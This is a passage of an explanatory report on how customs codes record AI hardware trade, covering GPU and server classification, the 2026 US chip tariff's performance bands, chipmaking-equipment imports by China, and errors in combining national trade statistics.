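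Accounts of how Nvidia classifies its own products are less clear. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, relayed a report that Nvidia's website put its DGX and HGX servers under 8471.50 and 8471.80, but did not say which product had which code. Bernstein's analysts used Nvidia's classifications to match the DGX and HGX families to all three subheadings. Some of the confusion may arise because the industry uses "HGX" for both the baseboard and a server built around it. A complete server belongs in 8471.50, whatever code its baseboard would have on its own.

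Nvidia lists the HS codes it uses for its products, along with their US export-control classifications, on a page called *export regulations*. This is the best place to check a particular model. But Nvidia provides the codes for information only, without guaranteeing that they are right, and customs authorities don't have to accept them. Nvidia also isn't always the importer, and a contract manufacturer or server maker that files its own declaration may choose a different code for the same board.

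The US decisions do not settle the question either. Under Wang's reasoning in the mining case, a board that cannot work without a central processor is a part or accessory, which points to 8473.30. CBP's view of SambaNova's finished box would suggest a unit of heading 8471 instead, but that leaves open whether eight GPUs with no central processor are a "processing unit" (8471.50) or an "other unit" (8471.80). US and Taiwanese records of the same trade split it differently among the three codes, so the total across all three is safer to use than the figure for any one code.

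For a short time, the choice between a chip code and a board code also greatly affected the duty. In early April 2025 the US exempted most semiconductors from its new country-by-country tariffs but not server hardware, as TrendForce noted at the time. With a 32% tariff planned for Taiwanese goods, an importer who could declare a GPU as a chip instead of a board stood to save almost a third of the GPU's value in duty. An unusual shift between headings 8542 and 8473 in the spring 2025 data could therefore reflect a change in how importers declared goods, not in the goods themselves. By September the exemption had widened, and CBP told the importer of the RTX 5090 box that its subheading was exempt.

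### The January 2026 tariff and its performance test

Six-digit codes were too coarse for the 25% chip tariff that President Trump announced on 14 January 2026. The annex to Proclamation 11002, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), therefore combines the three subheadings with the two performance bands. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, an alert from the law firm, gives their limits:

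- a total processing performance (TPP) between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

White & Case concluded that the targets were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and the calculations in the table support this. The table lists each chip's TPP, which is the maker's published speed for 8-bit operations multiplied by eight, and includes Nvidia's older H100 for comparison. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) also gives the H200's bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes per second.

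| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes, lower band |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 | 2,614.9 × 8 = 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes, upper band |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM version) | 1,979 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 3,350 | No, bandwidth too low |

The result for the H200 is consistent with a figure from a later export rule. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reported that a limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or 16,000 TPP each. At 15,832 TPP per chip, the limit equals about 758 chips.

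The export-control definition of TPP uses a chip's speed without *sparsity*, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Nvidia's headline figure for the H200, 3,958 trillion operations per second, assumes sparsity. Using that figure is a common mistake, and would give the H200 a TPP of 31,664, outside both bands. Doubling a maker's figure is usually a mistake too. The official formula multiplies by two because it counts each multiply-and-add step once, but makers' figures normally count each step as two operations already.

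The extra tariff lines that importers declare are in chapter 99 of the US schedule, which holds temporary tariff measures. White & Case lists nine of them:

| Line | Goods | Extra duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9903.79.01 | Within a band, with no exempt use | 25% |
| 9903.79.02 | Outside both bands | None |
| 9903.79.03 | Within a band, for US data centres | None |
| 9903.79.04 to 9903.79.09 | Within a band, for repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry or the public sector in the US | None |

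Suppose an importer brings in a $250,000 board with eight H200s. If the board is for a qualifying US data centre, the extra duty is zero. If it has no exempt use, the extra duty is 25%, or $62,500. The ordinary code, value and origin are the same in both cases. Eight loose H200 packages would not be subject to the extra duty, because they fall under 8542.31. USMCA treatment does not remove the duty, because the 25% is added to any preferential rate, according to the text reproduced by GOMSA (2026), a Mexican logistics group.

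The definition of a data centre is also narrow. According to Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232*, it means a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work. Imports for a smaller facility are subject to the tariff unless another exemption applies. White & Case noted that the original instructions did not say how importers should prove the intended use.

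US policy on exports to China helps explain the bands. When the tariff was introduced, the Commerce Department also began to consider export licences for H200-class chips, provided an independent US-based laboratory tested them first. Chips made in Taiwan therefore had to enter the US before going to China, and the 25% duty applied when they entered. These chips appear in trade statistics as US imports and then as US re-exports, so an analyst who looks only at imports would count them as additions to US computing capacity.

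### What has happened to the tariff since

The proclamation required the Commerce Secretary to report to the President by 1 July 2026 on the market for data-centre chips, so that the President could decide whether to change the tariff. In late August the report was still unpublished and the data-centre exemption still applied, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). That month *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a report that the government might also end the exemption. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government was preparing a "targeted" policy and that companies producing in the US would not pay tariffs (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026).

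In November, the US Trade Representative proposed a separate set of tariffs that would largely spare this hardware. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* lists servers and chips among the exemptions, although technology from China could face up to 10% extra. The public can comment until 5 January 2027.

The trade that the January tariff seems to have been aimed at has shrunk. Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. It then said it had stopped shipping them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

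The tariff's small effect is probably due more to its performance bands than to the data-centre exemption, which press accounts tend to credit. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, for example, gives the exemption as the reason $143.2 billion of processing units entered the US almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. But each GPU in a GB300 rack has a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second, far above both bands, so the tariff does not cover the rack. If the government ended the exemption but left the bands alone, the newest accelerators would still enter free of this duty.

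### Whether statistics by performance exist

Since 15 January 2026, US importers have had to state whether each good in the three subheadings contains a chip within the bands. CBP therefore has a record of trade by chip performance, which the HS has never provided. This record does not appear to be public. The regular import tables follow the ordinary ten-digit codes and do not separate goods declared under 9903.79.01 from those declared under 9903.79.02.

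Even if CBP published totals for all nine lines, readers could identify little from them beyond imports of the H200 and the MI325X. Line 9903.79.02 covers everything outside the bands, so a GB300 rack worth millions of dollars falls under the same line as computer cases and memory modules.

The duty figures in US import statistics allow a rough estimate of the share of imports that was taxed. DataWeb gives calculated duties for each ten-digit code and country of origin. Suppose imports of Taiwanese origin under one line of 8473.30 are worth $4 billion in a month, with calculated duties of $50 million. Ordinary duty on the line is zero. If the whole $50 million came from the 25% tariff, the tariff applied to $200 million of goods, or 5% of the total.

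That figure is an upper limit, because other additional duties may have contributed. CBP's ruling on the RTX 5090 box, for instance, mentions a 50% duty on the value of the aluminium in such products. Chinese goods are a poor choice for this calculation because many are already subject to a separate 25% tariff. The method also misses every H200 that enters under an exemption, including those for large US data centres.

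## Which codes cover chipmaking equipment, materials and data-centre goods

The codes for chips, boards and servers cover finished AI hardware. They don't cover the machines and materials used to make chips, or the switches, transformers and chillers that a data centre needs to run its servers. The machines matter most for a country that tries to make its own accelerators. If a Chinese factory makes an accelerator for a Chinese data centre, the machine that printed the chip's circuits was probably imported, even though the chip itself never crosses a border.

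### The parts of heading 8486

Most chipmaking equipment falls under heading 8486, which covers machines used only or mainly to make wafers, semiconductor devices, integrated circuits or flat panel displays. The subheadings below come from the WCO's *Harmonized System* database, and the examples are illustrative.

| Subheading | Machines for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8486.10 | Boules (the crystals that wafers come from) and wafers | Crystal-growing furnaces, wafer saws |
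| 8486.20 | Semiconductor devices and integrated circuits | Lithography, etching, deposition and ion-implantation machines |
| 8486.30 | Flat panel displays | Equipment for screen factories |
| 8486.40 | Masks, chip assembly, and handling of wafers and chips | Mask writers, chip bonders, wafer robots |
| 8486.90 | Parts and accessories of all these machines | Process chambers, wafer stages |

The machines for the main steps of chipmaking all fall under 8486.20. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive material. An etching machine then removes material from selected areas, usually with ionised gas, according to China Leadership Monitor. A deposition machine adds thin films. The factory repeats this cycle many times to build up the circuit.

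Subheading 8486.40 covers the machines that stack HBM and join it to a processor. The US divides it into three lines, which the trade-finance firm Drip Capital lists as masks, assembly and handling. Growth in US imports under the assembly code, 8486.40.0020, could be an early sign of new packaging plants in the country, although the same machines also package ordinary chips.

The WCO's Note 11 to chapter 84 gives heading 8486 priority over nearly every other heading, so a furnace or robot built for chip factories is classified there rather than with other furnaces or robots. Under the note, semiconductor devices also include light-emitting diodes and photosensitive devices, so 8486 covers machines for making solar cells. New solar factories can therefore raise a country's imports under 8486.20 without adding any capacity to make chips. Older schedules number this note 9, so a search for "Note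 11(C)" can miss them.

### Instruments, materials and parts outside the heading

Two subheadings in chapter 90 cover much of the equipment that checks chips. Electrical testers for wafers and chips belong in 9030.82, and optical instruments for inspecting wafers, chips and masks in 9031.41. AI has increased the demand for testers in particular, which trade data for heading 8486 alone would not show. Huxiu's *2026年6月三家国产半导体设备公司接连扩张 存储扩产与AI投资驱动景气周期* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reported that testing one AI chip now takes 10 to 30 minutes, whereas chip tests used to take milliseconds. It also reported that world sales of test equipment grew 55% in 2025, compared with 12% for the machines that build circuits on wafers.

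*China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (David and Stewart, 2024), a study for the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, adds both instrument codes to 8486.10, 8486.20, 8486.40 and 8486.90. It leaves out the subheading for flat panel machines, but its total still includes solar equipment and parts for flat panel machines. The total also misses some chipmaking tools that fall under other codes, probably including electron microscopes, which have their own heading, 9012.

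The materials are scattered across more headings. Blank wafers share heading 3818 with other doped materials for electronics. Photoresists normally go in 3707, with chemicals for developing photographs and X-ray films. Neon for the lasers in lithography machines shares 2804.29 with other rare gases. Many etching and deposition gases fall under other headings of chapter 28, alongside inorganic chemicals for different industries. A rise in trade under 3707 or 2804 is therefore weak evidence of chipmaking unless the supplier country sells little else under the code.

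Spare parts are also hard to track. Subheading 8486.90 covers parts made for these machines, but vacuum pumps fall under 8414 and valves under 8481, whichever machine they are for. Ceramic parts go in chapter 69 and many glass parts in chapter 70. A factory that mainly maintains old machines may therefore import many parts that are not recorded under 8486.

### Telling one lithography machine from another

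The six-digit codes do not separate extreme ultraviolet (EUV) from deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which is the most important distinction for AI chips. Subheading 8486.20 includes both, as well as etching tools that cost far less. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which print the finest circuits. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, put their price at $150 million to $400 million each. The Netherlands has blocked their export to China since 2019. DUV machines use light of a longer wavelength, and the best of them, called immersion machines, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

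Some national tariff lines distinguish between types of tool. China has separate lines for several, including chemical vapour deposition and dry plasma etching, and two for lithography. Line 8486.20.31 covers "step and repeat aligners", and 8486.20.39 covers other machines that project circuit patterns. Imports under the second line surged in 2023, although the first sounds like the more obvious one to check. For the EU, the data vendor AllThatStats lists only two lines under 8486.20, one for ultrasonic machine tools and one for everything else. Chinese import data are therefore a better guide to ASML's shipments than Dutch export data.

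Neither Chinese line separates immersion machines from older ones, but unit values can narrow the possibilities. In November 2023 China imported 16 lithography machines from the Netherlands for $762.7 million, according to Evertiq's *China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rise 1050%*, or $47.7 million each. Fedasiuk and Torres valued about 90 immersion machines at $5 billion to $7 billion, which is $56 million to $78 million each. Suppose that the other machines in the shipment cost $20 million each. If *x* is the number of immersion machines and they cost $78 million each:

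78*x* + 20(16 − *x*) = 762.7, so *x* ≈ 8

At $56 million each, the answer is about 12. The November shipment therefore probably included 8 to 12 immersion machines, but the range depends on an assumed price for the rest. The method can't identify models either. In September 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and better immersion machines but not for the NXT:1980i, and an average price isn't precise enough to show whether a machine was a model that needed a licence.

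The 1,050% increase in the headline is measured from a low base. It implies that China imported only about $66 million of Dutch lithography machines in November 2022, roughly the price of one immersion machine. For goods this expensive, comparing totals over six or twelve months is more informative than comparing single months.

### China's imports during the export controls

The table shows the main export controls alongside the annual totals that Silverado Policy Accelerator took from Chinese customs data. The 2024 figure is from its *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (2025), and the 2025 figure is from its *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026).

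| Year | Imports | Change as reported | New or tighter controls on equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Below the 2023 record | | US (October) |
| 2023 | $42.5 billion | Record | Japan (July), Netherlands (September), US (November) |
| 2024 | $49.2 billion | Up 17% | Netherlands (September), US (December) |
| 2025 | $51.1 billion | Up 4% | |

In the first five months of 2026, imports fell 12% from a year earlier, according to Huxiu, which did not list the codes it counted.

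That omission matters because totals for the same year differ. For 2024, TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025) gave $47.1 billion, about $2 billion less than Silverado's figure. The 2025 total also exceeds the whole Chinese equipment market. The industry association SEMI put that market at $49.3 billion, according to *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 芯智讯. Chinese toolmakers supplied about a fifth of it, so foreign sales should have been nearer $39 billion, or $12 billion less than the customs total. Solar equipment and spare parts for older machines probably explain much of that difference. The customs series is therefore useful for trends, but its level is not a reliable measure of spending on new chipmaking machines.

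China's largest suppliers of chipmaking equipment in 2023 were Japan ($11.1 billion), the Netherlands ($7.5 billion), Singapore ($6.9 billion) and the US ($5.9 billion), according to David and Stewart's data. The US share has since fallen. Silverado put it at 23% in 2016 and 9% in 2025, which would be about $4.6 billion. Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain shift*, which also used Chinese customs data, found only about $2 billion of imports from the US in 2025. The most likely reason for the gap is that Nikkei Asia counted fewer codes. The US was China's largest source of equipment parts in 2023 and one of its main sources of inspection instruments, so leaving those out would lower the US figure more than most other countries' figures.

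Nikkei Asia reported that imports from Singapore rose more than 17% in 2025 to a record $5.7 billion. David and Stewart give $6.9 billion for 2023, so joining the two series would show a false decline.

The US figure also does not measure how much China depends on US companies. The three largest US toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, earned nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025. Some of this was probably for services, which customs data leave out. All three have also moved production to Southeast Asia, and China counts a machine that Lam Research builds in Malaysia as a Malaysian import. China's equipment imports from Malaysia more than doubled in 2025, to $3.4 billion. Some shipments from Singapore are probably re-exports, since Singapore reported $9 billion of exports to China in 2023, well above what China reported importing from Singapore.

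### Stockpiling or ordinary expansion

Many accounts of the 2023 surge describe it as stockpiling: Chinese firms bought machines before they needed them because they expected to lose access. Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* quotes the economist Sander Tordoir, who said that China was buying from ASML before it lost access. The alternative explanation is that China was building many new chip factories and needed the machines anyway. China's push for its own chip industry predates the export controls.

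The timing suggests stockpiling, at least for lithography. China's total equipment imports were lower in the first half of 2023 than a year earlier, then rose sharply in the second half as the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect. The South China Morning Post reported that imports of Dutch lithography machines came to $2.58 billion from January to July. July alone accounted for $626 million, almost twice the monthly average for the previous six months.

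The surge was also concentrated in the goods most at risk. Apricitas' *The US-China Chip War is Escalating* found that China's imports under the main lithography line rose more than 270% in 2023, to over $7 billion. That implies an increase of about $5 billion, or 12% of all the equipment China imported that year. Even if the whole increase was stockpiling, it would not explain most of China's equipment imports, although firms may have stockpiled other tools too.

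The 17% growth in imports in 2024 fits simple stockpiling less well, because firms that had brought purchases forward should have bought less that year. ASML attributed some of its 2024 deliveries to China to older orders that supply problems had delayed, as Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* noted. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) found imports increasingly concentrated in Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing, where the major factories are. That suggests installation more than storage, though firms could also be storing equipment in warehouses near the factories.

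But stockpiling could have continued, because the deadline kept moving. The Netherlands extended its licence requirement to the NXT:1980i in September 2024 but still approved many exports. Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan of the Center for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese-owned factories imported about 90 of these machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* noted that ASML's accounts can't confirm the estimates, but the figures are at least possible, since ASML sold 129 and 131 immersion machines of all models worldwide in those years.

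Brown and Khan also found that China's share of ASML's immersion shipments rose from 26% in 2022 to between 60% and 70% from early 2024, well above its 42% share of world spending on chip equipment in 2024. Stockpiling is one possible reason. Another is that China can't buy EUV machines, so its factories have to expose the finest layers two to four times with immersion machines and need more of them for the same output, even if they stockpile none.

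The fall in China's equipment imports in 2026 allows a better test. South Korea's equipment imports rose 39% in the same five months, according to Dai, Li and Hwang (2026) in *Global Semi*, a note from the research firm Bernstein, so the fall was not part of a world slump. Huxiu attributes it to Chinese toolmakers, which it says hold about 31% of the home market for etching tools and 27% for deposition tools. If that is the whole explanation, imports of etching and deposition tools should have fallen and lithography imports should have held up, because Chinese firms make hardly any lithography machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reported plans for about five domestic immersion lithography machines in 2026.

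But lithography purchases seem to have fallen too. China's share of ASML's system sales dropped from 33% in 2025 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026. Unless ASML's total sales grew about 2.4-fold, its sales to China fell. Substitution can't explain much of this, but earlier stockpiling, refused licences or a pause between factory projects can. ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its sales in 2026 and expects factory construction there to support demand into 2027, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*.

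Most plausibly, factory construction explains the general level of China's imports, while fear of controls brought forward a large part of its lithography purchases. Monthly imports under 8486.20.39 would help test this. Stockpiling would be the better explanation if they recover while China's stock of machines is still underused, and expansion would be if they recover only as new factories open.

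### Why machines are a sign of later capacity

An imported lithography machine adds computing power only long after it clears customs. Engineers have to install and calibrate it, and the factory needs matching etching, deposition and inspection tools. Wafers then take months to go through production. Many chips fail, and the working ones still have to be packaged with memory.

Fedasiuk and Torres show how large the gap between equipment and output can be. They estimate that an immersion machine could make at most 2.4 million wafer passes a year, so the roughly 90 machines that China bought in 2024 could make at most 216 million. A modern 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps. If immersion machines did all of them, 216 million passes would be enough for at most 2.7 million wafers a year, each holding many chips. Yet Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, reportedly shipped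 only 800,000 accelerators in 2025, and most of those used wafers that TSMC had made in Taiwan before the controls took effect.

An analyst estimating China's computing power in 2025 from its 2024 equipment imports would therefore have counted chips that did not exist and missed the TSMC wafers used for most of the chips that did exist. Many of the machines also went to factories that make older kinds of chip for cars and appliances. Brown and Khan warn that firms could later move these machines to advanced production. Customs would not record such a move, because the machines would not cross a border.

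### Networking, power and cooling

The other goods in a data centre have many more uses than AI, and the most relevant codes include them all.

| Data-centre goods | Code | Other goods in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Network switches, routers, optical transceivers | 8517.62 | Home routers, telecoms equipment |
| Server power supplies, backup power units | 8504.40 | Phone chargers, solar inverters |
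| Transformers | 8504.21 to 8504.34 | Transformers for power grids and factories |
| Diesel and gas generating sets | 8502 | Generators for hospitals and building sites |
| Air conditioners and chillers | 8415, 8418 | Home air conditioners, refrigerators |
| Power and data cables | 8544 | Wiring for cars and buildings |

Network equipment comes closest to being useful. Note 6(D) to chapter 84 excludes it from the computer heading when it crosses the border separately, so the switches that link AI servers appear under 8517.62 unless they are already mounted in a rack.

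Trade data alone can't show whether data centres caused a rise in transformer imports. If data centres buy 10% of the transformers a country imports, doubling their purchases would raise the value of those imports by 10%. So would a 10% increase in transformer prices, or an increase of about 11% in everyone else's purchases. To separate these causes, an analyst would need the share that goes to data centres from another source, such as manufacturers' order books.

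Copper is even further removed from AI hardware. Horwich (2026) reports in *Much more than microchips*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that the value of US imports of refined copper cathodes has risen 150% since 2023. The economist Michael Waugh counts them among AI-related goods because data centres need copper for wiring and power equipment. But copper prices also rose over that period, and in 2025 traders rushed copper into the US ahead of a possible tariff. Homes, cars and power grids also use copper from these cathodes, and customs declarations don't record its end use.

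## Combining the records of different customs authorities

No customs authority records the whole route from a chip factory in Taiwan to a data centre, so an analyst usually has to combine records from several countries. These records differ in how they identify countries, classify goods, name trading partners and value shipments. Country codes come first, because a mistake in handling them can delete data before any other check begins.

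### Country codes and the missing Taiwan

Taiwan supplied about half of US imports of servers, boards and computer parts in July 2025, but its name does not appear in UN Comtrade's country list. UN Comtrade records Taiwan's trade under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified", code 490, whether Taiwan is the reporter or the partner. WITS, the World Bank's tool for querying trade data, uses the letters OAS for the same entry. ISO 3166, the international standard for country codes, gives Taiwan the number 158 and the letters TWN. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, also uses 158 in *Countries, all groups hierarchy* (2022).

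Several other reporters have a UN Comtrade code that differs from their ISO code, usually because their customs territory differs from the country itself. The table follows UN Comtrade's official list, with Taiwan added.

| Reporter | UN Comtrade code | ISO code | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 490 | 158 | UN practice on Taiwan's status |
| US | 842 | 840 | Includes Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands |
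| France | 251 | 250 | Includes Monaco and the overseas departments |
| Switzerland | 757 | 756 | Includes Liechtenstein |
| Norway | 579 | 578 | Includes Svalbard and Jan Mayen |
| India | 699 | 356 | Dates from a change of territory in the 1970s |

To add country names or regions to UN Comtrade data, an analyst *joins* it to a list of countries and regions, matching rows by code. Most such lists use ISO codes, which don't include 490, the Comtrade code that covers Taiwan. An "inner" join, the default in much software, keeps only the rows that match, so it drops Taiwan's rows without an error message.

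The next table shows this effect for US imports under 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. The figures come from the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026). They are approximate because the totals come mainly from UN Comtrade, while the figures for Taiwan come from the US Census Bureau.

| US imports | January 2023 | July 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
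| From all countries | $4.9 billion | $24.3 billion | 5.0-fold |
| From Taiwan | $1.3 billion | $12.9 billion | 9.9-fold |
| Left after the failed join | $3.6 billion | $11.4 billion | 3.2-fold |

The remaining series still rises steeply and looks plausible, which makes the mistake hard to notice. Using the wrong code for the US is less dangerous because a search for reporter 840 should return no data, and the analyst will look for the reason.

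National codes can cause a worse error by matching a row to the wrong country. Singapore is 112 in Japan Customs' *Country code list*, but 112 is the ISO number for Belarus. An analyst who joined Japanese export data to an ISO list would find large shipments of electronics to Belarus and none to Singapore. The US Census Bureau's four-digit codes, such as 3570 for Argentina, avoid this error because they cannot match a three-digit list.

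The remedy is to use each database's own country list. UN Comtrade's reporter and partner lists can be downloaded and include both UN numeric codes and ISO letter codes. After every join, the analyst should list the rows that did not match and check that the partners still add up to the reporter's "World" total.

Entries labelled "not elsewhere specified" also need care, because many data-cleaning scripts delete them as leftovers. One such entry, code 490 ("Other Asia, nes"), had exports of $474.6 billion in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Other Asia, nes Trade at a Glance*. CEPII, whose BACI database inherits the code, considers it a reliable stand-in for Taiwan except for a few reporting countries, although in principle it could include trade with other unspecified places in Asia. Trade under code 490 is not also counted under China, because UN Comtrade excludes Taiwan, Hong Kong and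 Macao from China's statistics.

Another way to avoid the problem is to take Taiwan's figures from a different source. *Taiwan's Trade*, a USITC working paper (Crotty 2024), used the Global Trade Atlas, a commercial database, and put Taiwan's 2022 exports under heading 8542 at $172.8 billion, more than ten times its exports under heading 8471. A failed join would therefore distort a study of chips even more than one of servers.

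### One shipment under two product codes

Even when two customs authorities record the same countries for a trade, they may record it under different product codes. In July 2025 the US recorded $12.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under the three subheadings, and Taiwan recorded $13.3 billion of exports to the US. The totals differ by less than 3%, but the Federal Reserve data show that the two authorities divided them very differently among the subheadings. The table gives the figures in billions of dollars, and those for 2024 are sums of the monthly data.

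| Subheading | US record, 2024 | Taiwanese record, 2024 | US record, July 2025 | Taiwanese record, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 (processing units, including servers) | 15.9 | 15.9 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| 8471.80 (other units) | 6.7 | 31.8 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 8473.30 (parts and accessories) | 25.0 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Total | 47.6 | 54.5 | 12.9 | 13.3 |

In 2024 the Taiwanese and US records agreed almost exactly for subheading 8471.50 but differed for the goods in the other two subheadings, which include accelerator boards. Taiwan recorded most of these goods as units of a computer, while the US recorded them as parts. The legal notes can be read to support either classification.

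By July 2025 the pattern had changed, and the US recorded more than twice as much trade under 8471.50 as Taiwan did. Taiwan's exports under 8473.30 had jumped from $1.0 billion in June to $4.8 billion, while its total for the three codes rose only from $11.7 billion to $13.3 billion. Most of the jump therefore came either from exporters reclassifying goods from the other two codes or from an unusual change in the mix of goods.

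This instability rules out a fixed correction factor. Taiwan's figure for 8473.30 was 27% of the US figure in 2024, which implies a factor of 3.7. Multiplying Taiwan's July 2025 figure by 3.7 would have given an estimate of $17.7 billion for US imports of parts, six times what the US recorded.

Comparing the records one code at a time would also leave $5.1 billion of US server imports from Taiwan with no matching Taiwanese export, and $3.6 billion of Taiwan's exports of other units with no matching US import. Both gaps nearly disappear in the total. Choosing the larger record for each code, on the theory that customs authorities miss trade more often than they record trade that didn't happen, is no better, because it gives $18.4 billion for July 2025, 42% more than the US total.

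The solution is to add the three codes together for each reporter before comparing anything, as de Soyres and colleagues did. Using four-digit headings instead would not be enough, because the main disagreement in 2024 was between headings 8471 and 8473. However, the combined total doesn't separate servers from boards, and it includes more ordinary computer goods than 8471.50 does alone.

### Goods that pass through a third country

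Import records usually list a good's country of origin, while export records usually list its last known destination. The two sets of records match if goods go straight from maker to user. If goods stop in a third country, the records can disagree even when every trader declares correctly.

Hong Kong and Singapore are the most important stops for Taiwanese electronics. Both were among Taiwan's five largest export markets in 2023, according to the World Bank's *Other Asia, nes trade balance, exports and imports*. Suppose that a Taiwanese firm sells boards to a trader in Hong Kong for $100 million, and that the trader sells them on to mainland China for $104 million. Ignoring freight, the four records look like this:

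| Record | Partner named | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's exports | Hong Kong | $100 million |
| Hong Kong's imports | Taiwan | $100 million |
| Hong Kong's re-exports | China | $104 million |
| China's imports | Taiwan, as country of origin | $104 million |

World exports of boards total $204 million, although only one set of boards exists. The bilateral records also don't match. China records $104 million of imports from Taiwan that Taiwan does not record as exports to China, and Hong Kong records $104 million of exports to China that China does not record as imports from Hong Kong.

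Import records are better than export records for most questions about where hardware ends up. According to UN Comtrade, import records usually follow the international rules more closely, because exporters may not know the final destination when goods leave, and customs officers check the origin of imports more carefully because tariffs depend on it. If the importing country also publishes the country of consignment, the analyst can see that the boards came through Hong Kong.

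A combined import total for China and Hong Kong, like the one that de Soyres and colleagues chart, also requires subtracting Hong Kong's re-exports to the mainland, because adding the two places' imports counts the boards twice. In the example this gives $100 million, not the $104 million that China recorded, because subtracting the re-exports removes the trader's margin.

US data separate re-exports from domestic exports. According to the *Guide to Foreign Trade Statistics*, an older manual for the data, foreign goods that gained value through further manufacturing in the US count as domestic exports. A server that a Texas factory builds around a Taiwanese H200 should therefore count as a domestic export, unlike an H200 that only stops at a US laboratory for testing on its way to China.

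Servers from Mexico cause a different kind of double counting, which subtracting re-exports does not remove. In the supply chain described in CBP's Pegatron ruling, Mexican workers build racks from Taiwanese trays, and both products fall under subheading 8471.50. Mexico exports the racks as manufactured goods, not re-exports, and their value includes the trays. A world total therefore includes the trays' value twice, once when they enter Mexico and again when they enter the US inside a rack.

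Mexico imported $28.4 billion of computer servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026 and exported $82.9 billion of servers to all countries, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026). Over the 12 months to June, 93.9% of the exports went to the US. If all the Taiwanese goods went into exported racks, adding the two flows counts them twice and gives $111.3 billion for servers worth $82.9 billion, an overstatement of 34%. The actual overstatement is probably somewhat lower, since some imports stay in Mexico and others are still in its factories when the period ends.

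The error from Mexico is smaller in the total that de Soyres and colleagues calculated, which was $272 billion of world imports in the first half of 2025. Mexico imported $17.3 billion of goods under the three codes in those six months. Even if it exported all of them again in racks, removing them would lower the world total by only 6%.

However, the double counting grows as assembly moves to third countries. Suppose that Taiwan ships complete racks worth $10 billion directly to the US one year. The next year it sends trays worth $8 billion to Mexico, which assembles them into the same number of racks and ships those to the US for $10 billion. World trade under 8471.50 rises from $10 billion to $18 billion, although US data centres receive no more servers than the year before.

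Total US imports avoid this problem, because each rack enters the country once. The split by country is less certain, because an importer may declare Taiwan as the origin of a rack from Mexico. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) found that Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of US trade in AI-related goods, so this uncertainty affects a large part of the total. For a world figure, an analyst can count only the imports of countries that install servers and exclude those of countries that mainly assemble them for export.

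Chips cross even more borders than servers. World chip exports were around $800 billion in 2023, according to UN data, but AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* points out that trade figures do not match where firms make chips and where buyers use them. Repeated crossings for packaging, testing and distribution probably explain much of the mismatch.

### Value, timing and missing lines

Freight is the best-known reason for a gap between two records, but it matters little for AI hardware. *BACI* (Gaulier and Zignago, 2010) estimated that freight and insurance add about 3% to the value of the average traded good, and that the share falls as a product's price per tonne rises. A loose accelerator is worth far more per tonne than most goods, so a 10% gap between two records of accelerator imports probably has another cause.

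Gaulier and Zignago note that some countries, including Algeria, Georgia and South Africa, leave freight out of import values. Subtracting an assumed 3% from every import record would make the comparison worse for such countries. Two statistical offices can also record different values for the same invoice if they convert it at different exchange rates.

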